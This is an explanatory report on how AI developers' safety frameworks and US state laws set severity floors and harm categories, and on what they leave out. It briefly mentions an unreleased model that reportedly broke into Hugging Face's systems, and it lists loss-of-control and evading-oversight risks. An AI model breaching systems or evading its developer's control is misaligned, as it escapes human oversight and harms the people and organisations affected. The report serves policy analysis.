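# How AI developers rank potential harms in risk assessment and what the rankings leave out

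## What it means to rank harms from AI

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, publish policies on the dangers that would lead them to delay or withhold a new model. A model is the trained program underneath a product such as Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini. The lists of dangers are short, and most include biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and some form of AI systems or AI research escaping human control. They mostly omit bias, emotional dependence on chatbots and gradual damage to public debate, which the companies address through usage rules and product tests. This amounts to a ranking of harms, though few companies present it as one. The ranking determines what staff test before a release and which test results can stop the release.

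### Hazard, harm and risk

Suppose a house has a loose stair carpet, an old gas boiler and damp in a bedroom wall. Each is a *hazard*, something that could do damage. The *harm* is the damage itself, in these cases a bruised hip, carbon monoxide poisoning or a child's asthma. *Likelihood* is the chance of the harm over a given period, *severity* is how bad it would be, and *risk* is the two considered together. People often use these terms more loosely. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), for example, uses the Society for Risk Analysis's definition of risk as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence".

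The textbook way to rank risks is to multiply the impact of each by its likelihood. ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, advises organisations to rank risks this way and spend effort in proportion, as Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) note in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Suppose somebody bruises a hip on the carpet once a year, and the boiler has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a family of four. The boiler's expected toll is 4 × 1/10,000 = 0.0004 deaths a year, against one bruise. The boiler therefore ranks first if a death counts for more than 2,500 bruises, which almost everyone would accept. But someone has to judge how bad a death is relative to a bruise before multiplication can rank the two risks.

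The damp wall is harder to rank because it does its damage over hundreds of nights, none of which matters much. A doctor may never be able to tell whether the damp or the pollen outside caused the asthma. This is *gradual harm*, damage that builds up through many small effects over months or years without a single event to mark it. A householder who considers only what could kill someone tonight will replace the boiler and may never fix the damp.

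AI developers mostly don't calculate risk by multiplying a harm's probability by its severity. Nuclear engineers can estimate risk from the past failure rates of components, but estimates for frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) are largely qualitative, as the Frontier Model Forum explains in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its members instead do something closer to sorting harms by two conditions. A harm must be at least as severe as the *severity floor*, the smallest harm a policy covers, and there must be a credible path to it, even if that path is unlikely.

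### Safety frameworks since 2023

Developers rank potential harms in a *safety framework*, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when a model has them. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) draws on practice in aviation, banking and nuclear power to set out what such a policy should contain: a way of identifying risks, a statement of how much risk the company will accept, measures that keep risk below that level, and rules about who decides.

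AI developers apply their harm rankings through if-then rules, and OpenAI's rules for biology are a typical example. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and OpenAI commits not to deploy it until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A model reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release.

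METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September of that year. Anthropic (2023) modelled its ladder of safety levels loosely on the US biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, and it committed itself to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. OpenAI followed on 18 December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), also directed at catastrophic risks. Then, at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies of this kind, and four more joined them later. By December 2025 METR, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, since updated), counted twelve published frameworks, covering these dangers:

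| Developer | Dangers covered, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; automated AI research; cyber operations |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical threats; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment (AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend) |
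| Meta | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological threats |
| Microsoft | CBRN weapons; offensive cyber operations; AI systems acting on their own |
| Amazon | CBRN weapons; offensive cyber operations; automated AI research |
| xAI | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control |
| NVIDIA | Cyberattacks; CBRN weapons; persuasion and manipulation; unlawful discrimination at scale |
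| Magic | Cyberattacks; automated AI research; self-replicating AI; biological weapons |
| Naver | Loss of control; misuse such as biochemical weapons |
| G42 | Biological threats; offensive cyber operations |
| Cohere | Malicious use (malware, child sexual exploitation); harmful outputs (illegal discrimination, insecure code) |

Lawmakers have since built on these documents. A company can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, under which it gives its framework to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, although Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation is still unclear. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists New York's RAISE Act among the laws based on these frameworks. A developer's once voluntary choice of what to put on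 its list therefore now has legal consequences.

The frameworks keep changing. Anthropic replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) with a third version in February 2026 and reached version 3.4 in July. The company no longer commits to keeping the risk from its own models at an acceptable level regardless of what competitors do. It separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry because, it argues, if a careful developer paused alone, careless ones might set the pace.

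In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its safety framework, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had judged that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the framework's Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both triggers concerned cyberattacks, which the framework already listed as a danger. OpenAI thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for safety documentation during training.

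### Two systems side by side

Most developers list a few catastrophic risks in their safety framework and handle other harms through a looser collection of usage rules, product tests and research. Anthropic has been open about this division since its 2023 policy, which placed AI risks on a spectrum and addressed "the more extreme end". The company described its work on misinformation, bias, toxicity and privacy as complementary. In a footnote, it limited the policy further to direct damage, calling "broader societal processes" in which AI plays an indirect part important but out of scope. Anthropic keeps this division in the 2026 version, assigning other concerns to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts so that the framework stays focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most.

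The Frontier Model Forum offers the fullest defence of the split. It describes a framework as an extra layer of scrutiny on top of broader risk policies. The Forum considers this layer most useful when a model adds danger beyond what existing tools such as search engines allow, the harm would be severe and large in scale, there is a credible pathway to it, and the effects "could be instantaneous or potentially irreversible once triggered", usually without enough warning for anyone to react in time.

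There is a decent practical case for stopping a release only over extreme risks. Stopping a release is expensive and blunt, and a company that reserved the right to do it over every kind of harm would probably never do it. When a harm gives early warning signs, a company can also respond after release, which it can't do with a pandemic. The Forum adds that governments everywhere acknowledge the extreme risks, while views of the others may vary by culture.

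Under the requirement about speed and irreversibility, a harm that accumulates over years can qualify only by being irreversible, because it is not instantaneous. The phrase "once triggered" also assumes a trigger, which a gradual harm may not have. The wording leaves room for a slow harm that nobody can undo. However, the Forum sees consensus emerging on CBRN weapons, advanced cyber threats and AI systems acting on their own, and none of these areas is included because of slow damage to people's judgement or relationships.

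### How a harm ends up lower

The plainest way for a developer to rank a harm low is to leave it out of its framework. OpenAI's first framework included persuasion, but its second, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), does not. OpenAI said that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", an explanation that the blogger thezvi quotes and rejects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The usage rules remain, but the framework no longer sets a threshold for persuasion or promises to hold back a model that crosses it.

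A developer can also keep a harm in the document but put it in a lower tier. *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, an article in The Decoder, describes how OpenAI separates Tracked Categories from Research Categories. OpenAI tests the tracked capability areas at each covered release, and the results can block that release. It studies the research areas and may later promote them, but a bad result there does not carry the same automatic consequence.

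The least visible way to rank a harm low is to list it but commit to little action on it. Cohere's framework covers illegal discrimination, which most of its competitors' frameworks don't, but METR found that it sets no capability thresholds, no timetable for evaluations, and no conditions for halting deployment or development. Nine of the twelve frameworks had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had them for halting development. Judging how a company ranks dangers therefore requires knowing how often it tests for each one and what a bad result obliges it to do, as well as which ones it lists.

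Cybersecurity has full status at OpenAI as a Tracked Category. Constantin reports that the company paused work on Astra when it found that the model might meet the Critical threshold. The 2025 framework has no threshold for emotional dependence, so no test result about dependence, however bad, could have triggered the same rule.

### How many harms there are to choose from

The most thorough attempt to list potential harms from AI is the AI Risk Repository, which a team based at MIT maintains. Slattery and colleagues found 74 documents that classify AI risks by searching the literature and taking suggestions from experts. They extracted 1,725 risks from these documents and sorted them into seven domains and 24 groups. The groups cover harms such as toxic content, privacy violations, fraud, weapons, inequality and environmental damage, as well as the welfare of AI systems.

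The 1,725 entries overstate the number of distinct risks, because many are different authors' names for the same thing. The team could place only 1,506 of them (87%) in the 24 groups, because the rest lacked detail or did not fit the definition of risk well enough. The repository also does not record how likely or severe any risk is, so a group with many entries is one that many people have written about, not necessarily a dangerous one. Single lists tend to be partial, with the average document covering 8 of the 24 groups and the widest covering 20. Safety frameworks are narrower than most of these documents by design, but it is more worrying that they seem to have few ways of getting wider. Stelling and colleagues scored most developers near zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already identified.

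The harms that experts on the whole field consider most severe only partly match the developers' lists. Saeri and colleagues had 272 experts rate all 24 groups for likelihood and severity from 2025 to 2030. The five rated most severe included weapons and dangerous capabilities, the centralisation of power, and false information. The last two have no entries of their own in the twelve frameworks.

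Social harms are missing from the frameworks even though two taxonomies had described them before Anthropic published its first policy. In 2021, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind published *Ethical and Social Risks of Harm from Language Models*, which described 21 risks in six areas, including misinformation and the harms that follow when users treat a conversational system as if it were a person. The MIT team later built its seven domains on that group's work. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2023), by Renee Shelby and colleagues, reviewed the computing literature and sorted the harms it found there into five kinds: demeaning portrayals of groups, unfair allocation of jobs or loans, worse service for some users, harms between people (including loss of agency), and harms to social systems.

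### Three kinds of gradual harm

Three of the 24 groups matter most for judging whether developers' rankings favour sudden catastrophe. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines each of them, and an invented case helps illustrate each.

*Autonomy* is a person's ability to form their own beliefs and values and to act on them. Damage to it falls under what the Initiative calls loss of human agency, in which people hand key decisions to AI systems and may feel disempowered or become "cognitively enfeebled". For example, a man of 22 might ask a chatbot whether to take a job, then how to answer a difficult message from his sister, then how to vote. By 25, he might no longer form a view before he asks. If the chatbot's answers were sensible, a tester who graded any one of those conversations would pass it.

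Harm to social life belongs with *overreliance*, which means trusting or depending on an AI system more than its reliability or the user's interests warrant. The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists emotional dependence and weakened social ties among the effects of overreliance. For example, a widow might find comfort in talking to a companion chatbot most evenings, but stop going to her weekly card game and gradually lose touch with her friends. If she later broke her wrist, she would have nobody nearby to call.

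*Epistemic health* is how well people and institutions can find out what is true, correct mistakes and agree on basic facts. For example, a town's residents might switch from the local newspaper to AI summaries of it. The newspaper would lose its readers and close, the summaries would then rely on the council's press releases, and no reporter would notice when a building contract went wrong. The closest group in the MIT taxonomy, loss of consensus reality, concerns personalised misinformation that traps people in their existing beliefs. That group is too narrow to cover this case because every summary might have been accurate.

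The entries in METR's table closest to any of these are harmful manipulation at Google DeepMind and persuasion and manipulation at NVIDIA. *Harmful manipulation* means changing what people believe or do by bypassing their capacity to reason. It is a serious danger and overlaps with damage to autonomy, but it would not cover the cases of the young man, the widow or the town, because nobody in them is manipulating anyone.

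## How severe a harm must be to count

A severity floor affects a release decision before anyone tests a model. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (version 2, April 2026) describes the order of work most clearly. Staff first choose the outcomes that the company has to prevent. They then trace how somebody could bring each one about, work out what a model would need to be able to do to help, and build tests for those abilities. The floor applies only to the first step, but all the later steps depend on that choice. Nobody builds a test for a harm that falls below the floor, so no test result can put it back on the list.

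OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, concluded that Astra met the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The threshold did not require anyone to estimate how many people such attacks might kill, because OpenAI had already decided in April 2025 that this kind of ability could lead to catastrophe.

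When staff choose which outcomes to assess, they would leave out a young man who no longer forms a view before he asks a chatbot, a widow who quits her card game and a town that loses its newspaper. Nobody dies in these cases, and the financial losses are small or hard to trace.

### Floors and lists in force

OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, but it still applied the April 2025 version to Astra in September. Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December and still lists version 3.4 as current. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. METR compared the frameworks of Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA and Cohere in December 2025.

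| Developer | Severity floor, or the nearest equivalent | Risks covered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (version 2, April 2025) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | Biological and chemical threats; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) | No number; the most severe harms, such as existential threats or destabilised global systems | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research in key domains |
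| Google (version 3.1, April 2026) | No number; "severe" harm, with a lower tier for "significant" harm | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
| Meta (version 2, April 2026) | No number; large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible harm | Chemical and biological threats; cybersecurity; loss of control |
| Microsoft (December 2025) | Grades each capability from low to critical | CBRN weapons; offensive cyber operations; AI systems acting on their own |
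| Amazon (December 2025) | Severe risks to public safety | CBRN weapons; offensive cyber operations; automated AI research |
| xAI (December 2025) | Relies heavily on numerical test scores | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control |
| NVIDIA (December 2025) | Not limited to catastrophe | Cyberattacks; CBRN weapons; persuasion and manipulation; unlawful discrimination at scale |
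| Cohere (December 2025) | Not limited to catastrophe | Malware; child sexual exploitation; illegal discrimination; insecure code |

Of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, only OpenAI puts a number on severity in its voluntary framework. OpenAI sets no time limit for the deaths or losses and does not require them to come from one event. On a literal reading, a product that cost 200 million people $1,000 each would meet the threshold, because the total is $200 billion. The harm would still have to pass OpenAI's other tests, including whether its effects are immediate or impossible to remedy.

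A severe harm can still be left off the main list. Few things could kill more people than a nuclear weapon, yet OpenAI keeps nuclear and radiological threats among its lower-tier Research Categories. Meta also treats them as an emerging area, reasoning that would-be attackers mostly lack materials, which a model can't supply.

NVIDIA and Cohere also consider harms short of catastrophe. METR notes that both emphasise domain-specific risks, and both cover illegal discrimination, which can harm a single person, such as someone wrongly refused a loan. But their wider lists are less binding. Neither framework had capability thresholds or conditions for halting a deployment, although NVIDIA's had some conditions for halting development.

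### Floors without numbers

A threshold defined in words is harder to check than a numerical one, but it can include harms that a death count would miss. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and gives existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. That threshold sounds higher than OpenAI's, since an attack that killed 5,000 people would meet OpenAI's definition but probably wouldn't destabilise any global system. Anthropic's wording also covers more kinds of harm, because a global system could in principle break down without anyone dying. If people in most countries could no longer agree on who had won an election, the phrase would arguably apply.

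Anthropic gives one concrete benchmark for severity, the COVID-19 pandemic, which killed millions of people. Its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons concerns those that could do at least as much damage. For weapons that already exist, the policy refers only to "serious potential for catastrophic damages", and an outsider can't tell whether that means hundreds of deaths or hundreds of thousands.

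Google's Critical Capability Levels mark the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is "significant but not severe". It doesn't define "significant" or "severe" in deaths or dollars. In the CBRN domain, a model reaches the tracked level if it gives people with modest resources enough help to create a material risk of smaller-scale attacks. At either level, Google must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model externally. Only the critical level also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the company has reduced the severe risks enough.

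The lower tier makes Google's severity cutoff less sharp, but so far it exists only for weapons and for the combined domain of automated AI research and misalignment. Cyberattacks and manipulation don't have one yet, though Google may add more. The change doesn't affect overreliance, because it isn't one of Google's domains.

Meta seems to set a much lower threshold for familiar crimes and weapons than its general definition of catastrophic outcomes suggests. It defines these outcomes as devastating for humanity, yet the cyber outcomes on its list need only cause "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss". In one of its scenarios, attackers hold a company to ransom or steal its most valuable intellectual property, which would badly harm the company but would not devastate humanity. Its chemical and biological list likewise begins with "medium-impact" weapons.

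A framework has to specify how much of a harm the model must be responsible for, as well as how large the harm must be. In Meta's 2025 framework, the test was mostly whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. In the 2026 version, it is whether the model would "substantially contribute", which Meta defines as being a material factor. That condition is much easier to meet, which matters for any harm with several causes, such as loneliness, since a chatbot is almost never the only reason somebody is lonely.

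### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

The legal floors are far lower than OpenAI's voluntary one. California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to foreseeable and material risks that a model will materially contribute to a catastrophe. The harm must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does something on a short list:

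- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The condition "arising from a single incident" presumably covers deaths as well as property damage. If it applied only to property damage, so would the list of pathways, which is attached to the same phrase. Then 51 deaths by any route would count, while property damage would have to follow a listed route, and it is hard to believe that legislators meant this.

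The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and did not require the harm to come from a single incident. The harm had to result from a CBRN weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it into line with California's law, and the amended definition uses California's figures and its single-incident wording.

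OpenAI responded to the new laws with a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. It serves as the company's official framework under SB 53 and as a public summary of its practices under the EU's Code of Practice. The earlier Preparedness Framework stays in place, and OpenAI (2026) calls it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, so the company now has two severity floors. The floor in the newer document is more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property damage or losses, "arising from a single incident". If "thousands" in the older one means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, the older floor is about 40 times higher in lives and 200 times higher in money.

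OpenAI writes that its definition of systemic risk "includes" foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, "including" those that reach 50 deaths or $1 billion. These legal figures are therefore examples rather than a limit, and OpenAI could treat a harm that built up over years as systemic without changing the definition. The definition is probably this broad because the document has to cover both the EU's idea of systemic risk and California's idea of catastrophe. But OpenAI then narrows the scope to four categories: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A slow harm outside those four would satisfy the definition but have no place in the assessment.

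The new floor is 40 times lower, but the tests have barely changed. For biology and chemistry, the new document's upper two tiers repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word, and its cyber tiers also follow the older thresholds closely.

A tester can find out whether a model helps a novice make a toxin, but not whether the novice would go on to kill 60 people or 6,000. The number in a severity floor (the minimum harm that counts) therefore affects which kinds of harm get a threshold much more than it affects where a company sets the threshold for weapons or cyberattacks.

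Anthropic keeps the legal definitions out of its Responsible Scaling Policy and addresses them in separate compliance documents. It has also proposed its own definition for future laws in *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), a set of recommendations to governments from June 2026. The framework defines a catastrophic risk as one of "significant death, injury, or damage". This wording includes no numerical threshold or single-incident requirement, though a footnote recommends staying consistent with SB 53, which has both.

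### Sixty deaths in one attack, six hundred in a year

Suppose a man with a basic knowledge of chemistry uses a model to make nerve gas and releases it in a railway station, killing 60 people. Now suppose a popular chatbot tends to tell people with chest pain that they have indigestion, and over a year 600 people die who would have lived if they had called an ambulance. None of these 600 people knew each other, and each conversation, taken alone, looks like an ordinary mistake.

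California's definition covers the gas attack but not the medical advice, even though the advice caused ten times as many deaths. The medical advice is excluded both because its 600 deaths didn't come from a single incident and because mistaken reassurance isn't one of the listed pathways, so deleting the words "single incident" from the law would not be enough to include them.

If 600 people who had never met each used the model to make a little nerve gas and killed one person with it, the weapon would be on California's list and the death toll would be far above 50. The poisonings would fall outside the state's definition only because they were 600 incidents rather than one.

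| Floor | 60 deaths in one gas attack | 600 deaths from medical advice | 600 separate poisonings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Too few deaths | Too few deaths | Too few deaths |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Almost certainly too small | Almost certainly too small | Almost certainly too small |
| Google's Frontier Safety Framework | Perhaps "significant" | Size unclear; no matching domain | Perhaps "significant" |
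| Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework | Size unclear; chemical weapons are listed | Unfolds gradually, so probably outside | Size unclear; chemical weapons are listed |
| SB 53, and the amended RAISE Act | Counts | Fails on the single incident and the pathway | Fails on the single incident only |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Too few deaths | Counts only if a person giving the advice would have committed a serious enough crime | Counts |
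| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Counts | Definition leaves room; no matching category | Definition leaves room; CBRN is a category |

New York's original wording gives the opposite result to California's for two of the cases. It leaves out the attack on the station, because 60 is below its threshold of 100, and it covers the separate poisonings, because it doesn't require the harm to come from one incident. The choice between the two texts therefore affected whether harm spread across smaller incidents counts, at least where a weapon or a crime is involved.

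All three cases fall short of the "thousands" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but the company would treat them very differently. Its High threshold for biology and chemistry sets no minimum number of victims per attack, so a model that could help with the gas attack would very likely cross it and need safeguards before release. The framework covers chemical weapons because the worst attacks could kill thousands, and the same safeguards also apply to smaller attacks. Bad medical advice has no such category, so any effort to prevent its 600 deaths would have to come from elsewhere in the company.

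If the chatbot's medical advice continued to cause 600 deaths a year, the total would reach 2,400 after four years. OpenAI's figure has no time limit, so on the count of deaths alone, the advice would then have met the floor, while the attack on the station never would. A developer would fairly reply that it would correct the chatbot long before the fourth year, but somebody would have to notice the problem first. If the chatbot had 600 million users, the deaths would amount to one user in a million each year, and a tester who read 10,000 conversations at random would probably not find one that led to a death.

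The harm from a single incident can unfold over years, as long as it has a common starting point. If someone released an engineered virus, deaths over three years in a hundred countries would still plausibly arise from one incident. SB 53 ties the incident to the model doing something on the list, which suggests an act by the model rather than a decision to launch it. A lawyer could argue, with some merit, that the harm from the medical advice also came from one incident, the release of a faulty model, much as a contaminated batch of medicine is one event however many patients take it, but this fits the wording of SB 53 less well.

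There's a good argument for the wording. Very widely used products, such as cars and painkillers, are nearly always involved in more than 50 deaths. Without a single-incident condition and a list of pathways, a popular chatbot might permanently count as a catastrophic risk, even if it saved more people than it harmed. The same chatbot that wrongly reassured 600 people could have sent 6,000 others to hospital in time. A regulator would have to work out the balance, which is slow and open to dispute, but would need no statistics to establish that 60 people had died in a station.

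But this is a reason to measure gradual harm differently, and it doesn't mean the harm is less serious. Legislators could, for instance, set a threshold based on excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond those expected without the product. They would then need evidence about what users would have done otherwise. Developers are in the best position to collect that evidence but have little legal reason to do so.

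### Social harms that enter indirectly

Developers list some social harms as consequences of a technical capability. The clearest example is a threshold in Anthropic's policy for AI that can automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. Anthropic's stated worry is that fast progress could threaten international security or cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". A shift of power between countries doesn't kill anyone by itself, so this is a political harm on a list made up mostly of weapons and AI that escapes human control.

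The threshold measures research and includes no measure of power. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research. It will treat the threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It will also treat the threshold as met if AI progress reaches double its earlier pace, or the company expects it to, provided that automation is plausibly a large part of the reason and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

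The word "rapid" also limits how far Anthropic's threshold covers the centralisation of power, which the experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed rated among the most severe risks. The threshold would apply if one country or company suddenly pulled ahead through automated research, but not if a few companies gained influence over 15 years as more people came to rely on their products for news, work and advice. Anthropic's June proposal to lawmakers leaves out even the sudden case. It includes automated research only because such research could accelerate or amplify the risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

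Google similarly treats damage to a capacity as a harm. It justifies its thresholds for automated AI research partly by the danger that models capable of it could "reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks". Meta goes furthest in this direction. It doesn't try to name the final catastrophe for loss of control, because it considers many of the possibilities unforeseeable. Instead, it looks for the failure of particular safeguards, such as the ability to evaluate a model before release, and assumes that catastrophe would eventually follow.

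Meta's framework includes a gradual harm among the scenarios that the company is still researching. In this scenario, a loss of human oversight, people depend on AI for supervision for so long that their own skills erode. Meta writes that this erosion "can be gradual" and that effective intervention may "inadvertently become infeasible". The young man who asks a chatbot before he forms a view has much the same problem, though in his own life rather than in the operation of a facility such as a power station. Meta has no release threshold for this scenario. Under its general rule, catastrophic harms that unfold gradually may not meet its criteria for inclusion, in which case other safety processes deal with them.

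The lists also count harm made up of many small injuries, if a criminal causes it. One of Meta's cyber outcomes is large-scale fraud, including scams in which an AI system befriends and grooms victims over a long period. Each victim is defrauded separately, but Meta counts their combined losses as a catastrophic outcome. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity also relies partly on adding up harms, because the risk it describes includes a growing volume of the kinds of attack that already happen.

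Developers already add up small harms when they assess fraud, and they count damage to human control of AI as a harm even before it leads to disaster. An argument for listing damage to epistemic health could draw on both precedents. Losing its only reporter makes a town worse at catching corruption, and when thousands of towns lose theirs, the whole country becomes worse at catching many kinds of wrongdoing. The argument still lacks a model capability that testers could measure, and an account of how that capability would cause the damage, as specific as the steps in a scam.

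### The case for a high floor

Developers defend high severity thresholds as proportionate. OpenAI explains in a footnote that it set a high threshold so that the worst risks get "attention commensurate with their magnitude". Google DeepMind (2025) likewise says its framework addresses risks "in proportion to their severity" and reserves its critical levels for the threats that need the strictest governance.

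The argument is stronger because a high floor keeps some people at a company working on threats such as an engineered pandemic, whatever is in the news. Ordinary harms produce complaints, headlines and lawsuits every week, but a pandemic would produce none until it happened, so a team that ranked its work by the number of incidents so far would never get round to it. OpenAI makes the related point that past deployments are a good guide to existing risks, whereas new risks may call for substantial safeguards against harms that have never occurred.

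A floor is a poor way to achieve proportion, however. Under a proportional rule, a harm that killed 1,000 people would get half as much attention as one that killed 2,000. Under OpenAI's floor, it gets none from the framework, while the larger harm can hold up a release. The mismatch is worse when likelihood is included. An attack that would kill 10,000 people and has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year has an expected toll of 100 deaths a year. A fault that is certain to kill 600 people a year has six times that toll, yet only the attack is above the floor. Someone could still put the attack first, for instance because the 1 in 100 estimate might be far too low, but that would be an argument about uncertainty, not proportion.

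OpenAI notes in the same footnote that its wider safety work covers many harms below the floor, and Meta allows final deployment decisions to take account of factors outside its framework. A harm below the floor therefore isn't necessarily neglected. But the framework commits the company in advance to safeguards before release only for harms above the floor. Staff can cite that commitment if a launch date conflicts with it, whereas they have to persuade the company each time they want safeguards against a less severe harm.

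Google's two tiers are more proportionate than a single severity threshold, because Google applies its process for mitigating and accepting risk "proportionately" at the lower level. A developer could use the same design to include gradual harms, with a lower tier that requires testing and a written judgement before release but not a full safety case. Google already has a written procedure for its lower tier, but so far it has applied that procedure only to smaller versions of dangers already on its list.

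## Why persuasion was dropped and partly restored

In April 2025, OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a risk that could hold up a release. In the same document, it published five tests for deciding which harms to put on its list. Severity is only one of them, so a harm can be severe enough and still be left off. Google DeepMind did the opposite with persuasion five months later. By May 2026, OpenAI had brought manipulation back into its paperwork because of European rules, though not into its main framework.

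### The five tests for a Tracked Category

OpenAI makes a capability a Tracked Category only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. It credits Meta for part of this scheme in a footnote. Meta (2025) had published four criteria that February and required a risk to meet all of them. Meta said it wanted to focus on the most urgent outcomes rather than a wide range of theoretical risks. OpenAI kept the four criteria with small changes and added measurability.

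A risk is *plausible* if someone can trace a causal pathway from the model's abilities to a severe harm. For the gas attack on the railway station, the pathway would run from the model's instructions, through the purchase of ingredients, to the release of the gas. Meta also wanted its staff to be able to simulate at least one scenario along the pathway, so that they would have some evidence for their decision.

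OpenAI considers a risk *measurable* only if it can build or borrow tests of abilities that closely track the potential for harm. This depends on the assessor's tools, not on the size of the harm. For example, OpenAI keeps nuclear weapons among its Research Categories, despite the harm they can cause, partly because the necessary expertise is classified and nobody can study the risk fully outside a classified setting.

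The condition still has a practical reason behind it, since a rule such as "if the model can do this, hold it back" is useless if nobody can tell whether the model can do it. But good tests tend to exist where companies have already paid for them. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the framework, describes the Tracked Categories as areas with "mature evaluations". If a company stops tracking a harm because it lacks good tests, it has less reason to develop them.

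A capability meets the *severe* test if it leads to harm above the severity floor in at least one plausible scenario, even if most of its uses are harmless, as most uses of biology are. Meta called this test "catastrophic".

A harm is *net new* if nobody could cause it in the same way, or at the same scale or cost, without advanced AI. The sect Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, but it had trained chemists and plenty of money. If AI let a lone novice do the same, the harm would count as net new because the attacker is different. OpenAI suggests comparing against the tools available in 2021. Meta's wording included no date, so a harm could in principle stop being net new once rival models had made it easy.

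Finally, a harm must be either *instantaneous*, meaning that people feel it as soon as the outcome occurs, or *irremediable*, meaning that nobody can feasibly put it right. OpenAI took this wording almost directly from Meta. A slow harm can qualify only if it has no feasible remedy.

### A pathogen, a campaign and a companion

In one hypothetical case, an expert uses a model to design and make a new pathogen. In another, a political party uses one to hold private conversations with 30 million voters, each tailored to the voter's fears. In a third, millions of people come to depend on a chatbot for company, as the widow who gave up her card game did. OpenAI hasn't published its reasoning for cases like these, but its wording supports the following readings.

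| Test | New pathogen | Mass political persuasion | Emotional dependence on a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Passes | Passes if changed votes could lead to severe harm | Passes for harm to individuals; the route to mass harm is less clear |
| Measurable | Passes; experts can mark answers about laboratory work | Doubtful; testers can measure changed opinions but not lost elections | Probably fails; the harm depends on months of use as well as the model |
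| Severe | Passes; perhaps millions of deaths | Depends on whether later repression or war counts | Depends on whether many small harms add up |
| Net new | Passes for attackers who could not have done it in 2021 | Depends; propaganda is old, but tailored conversation at almost no cost is new | Depends; companion chatbots existed before 2021 but were less capable |
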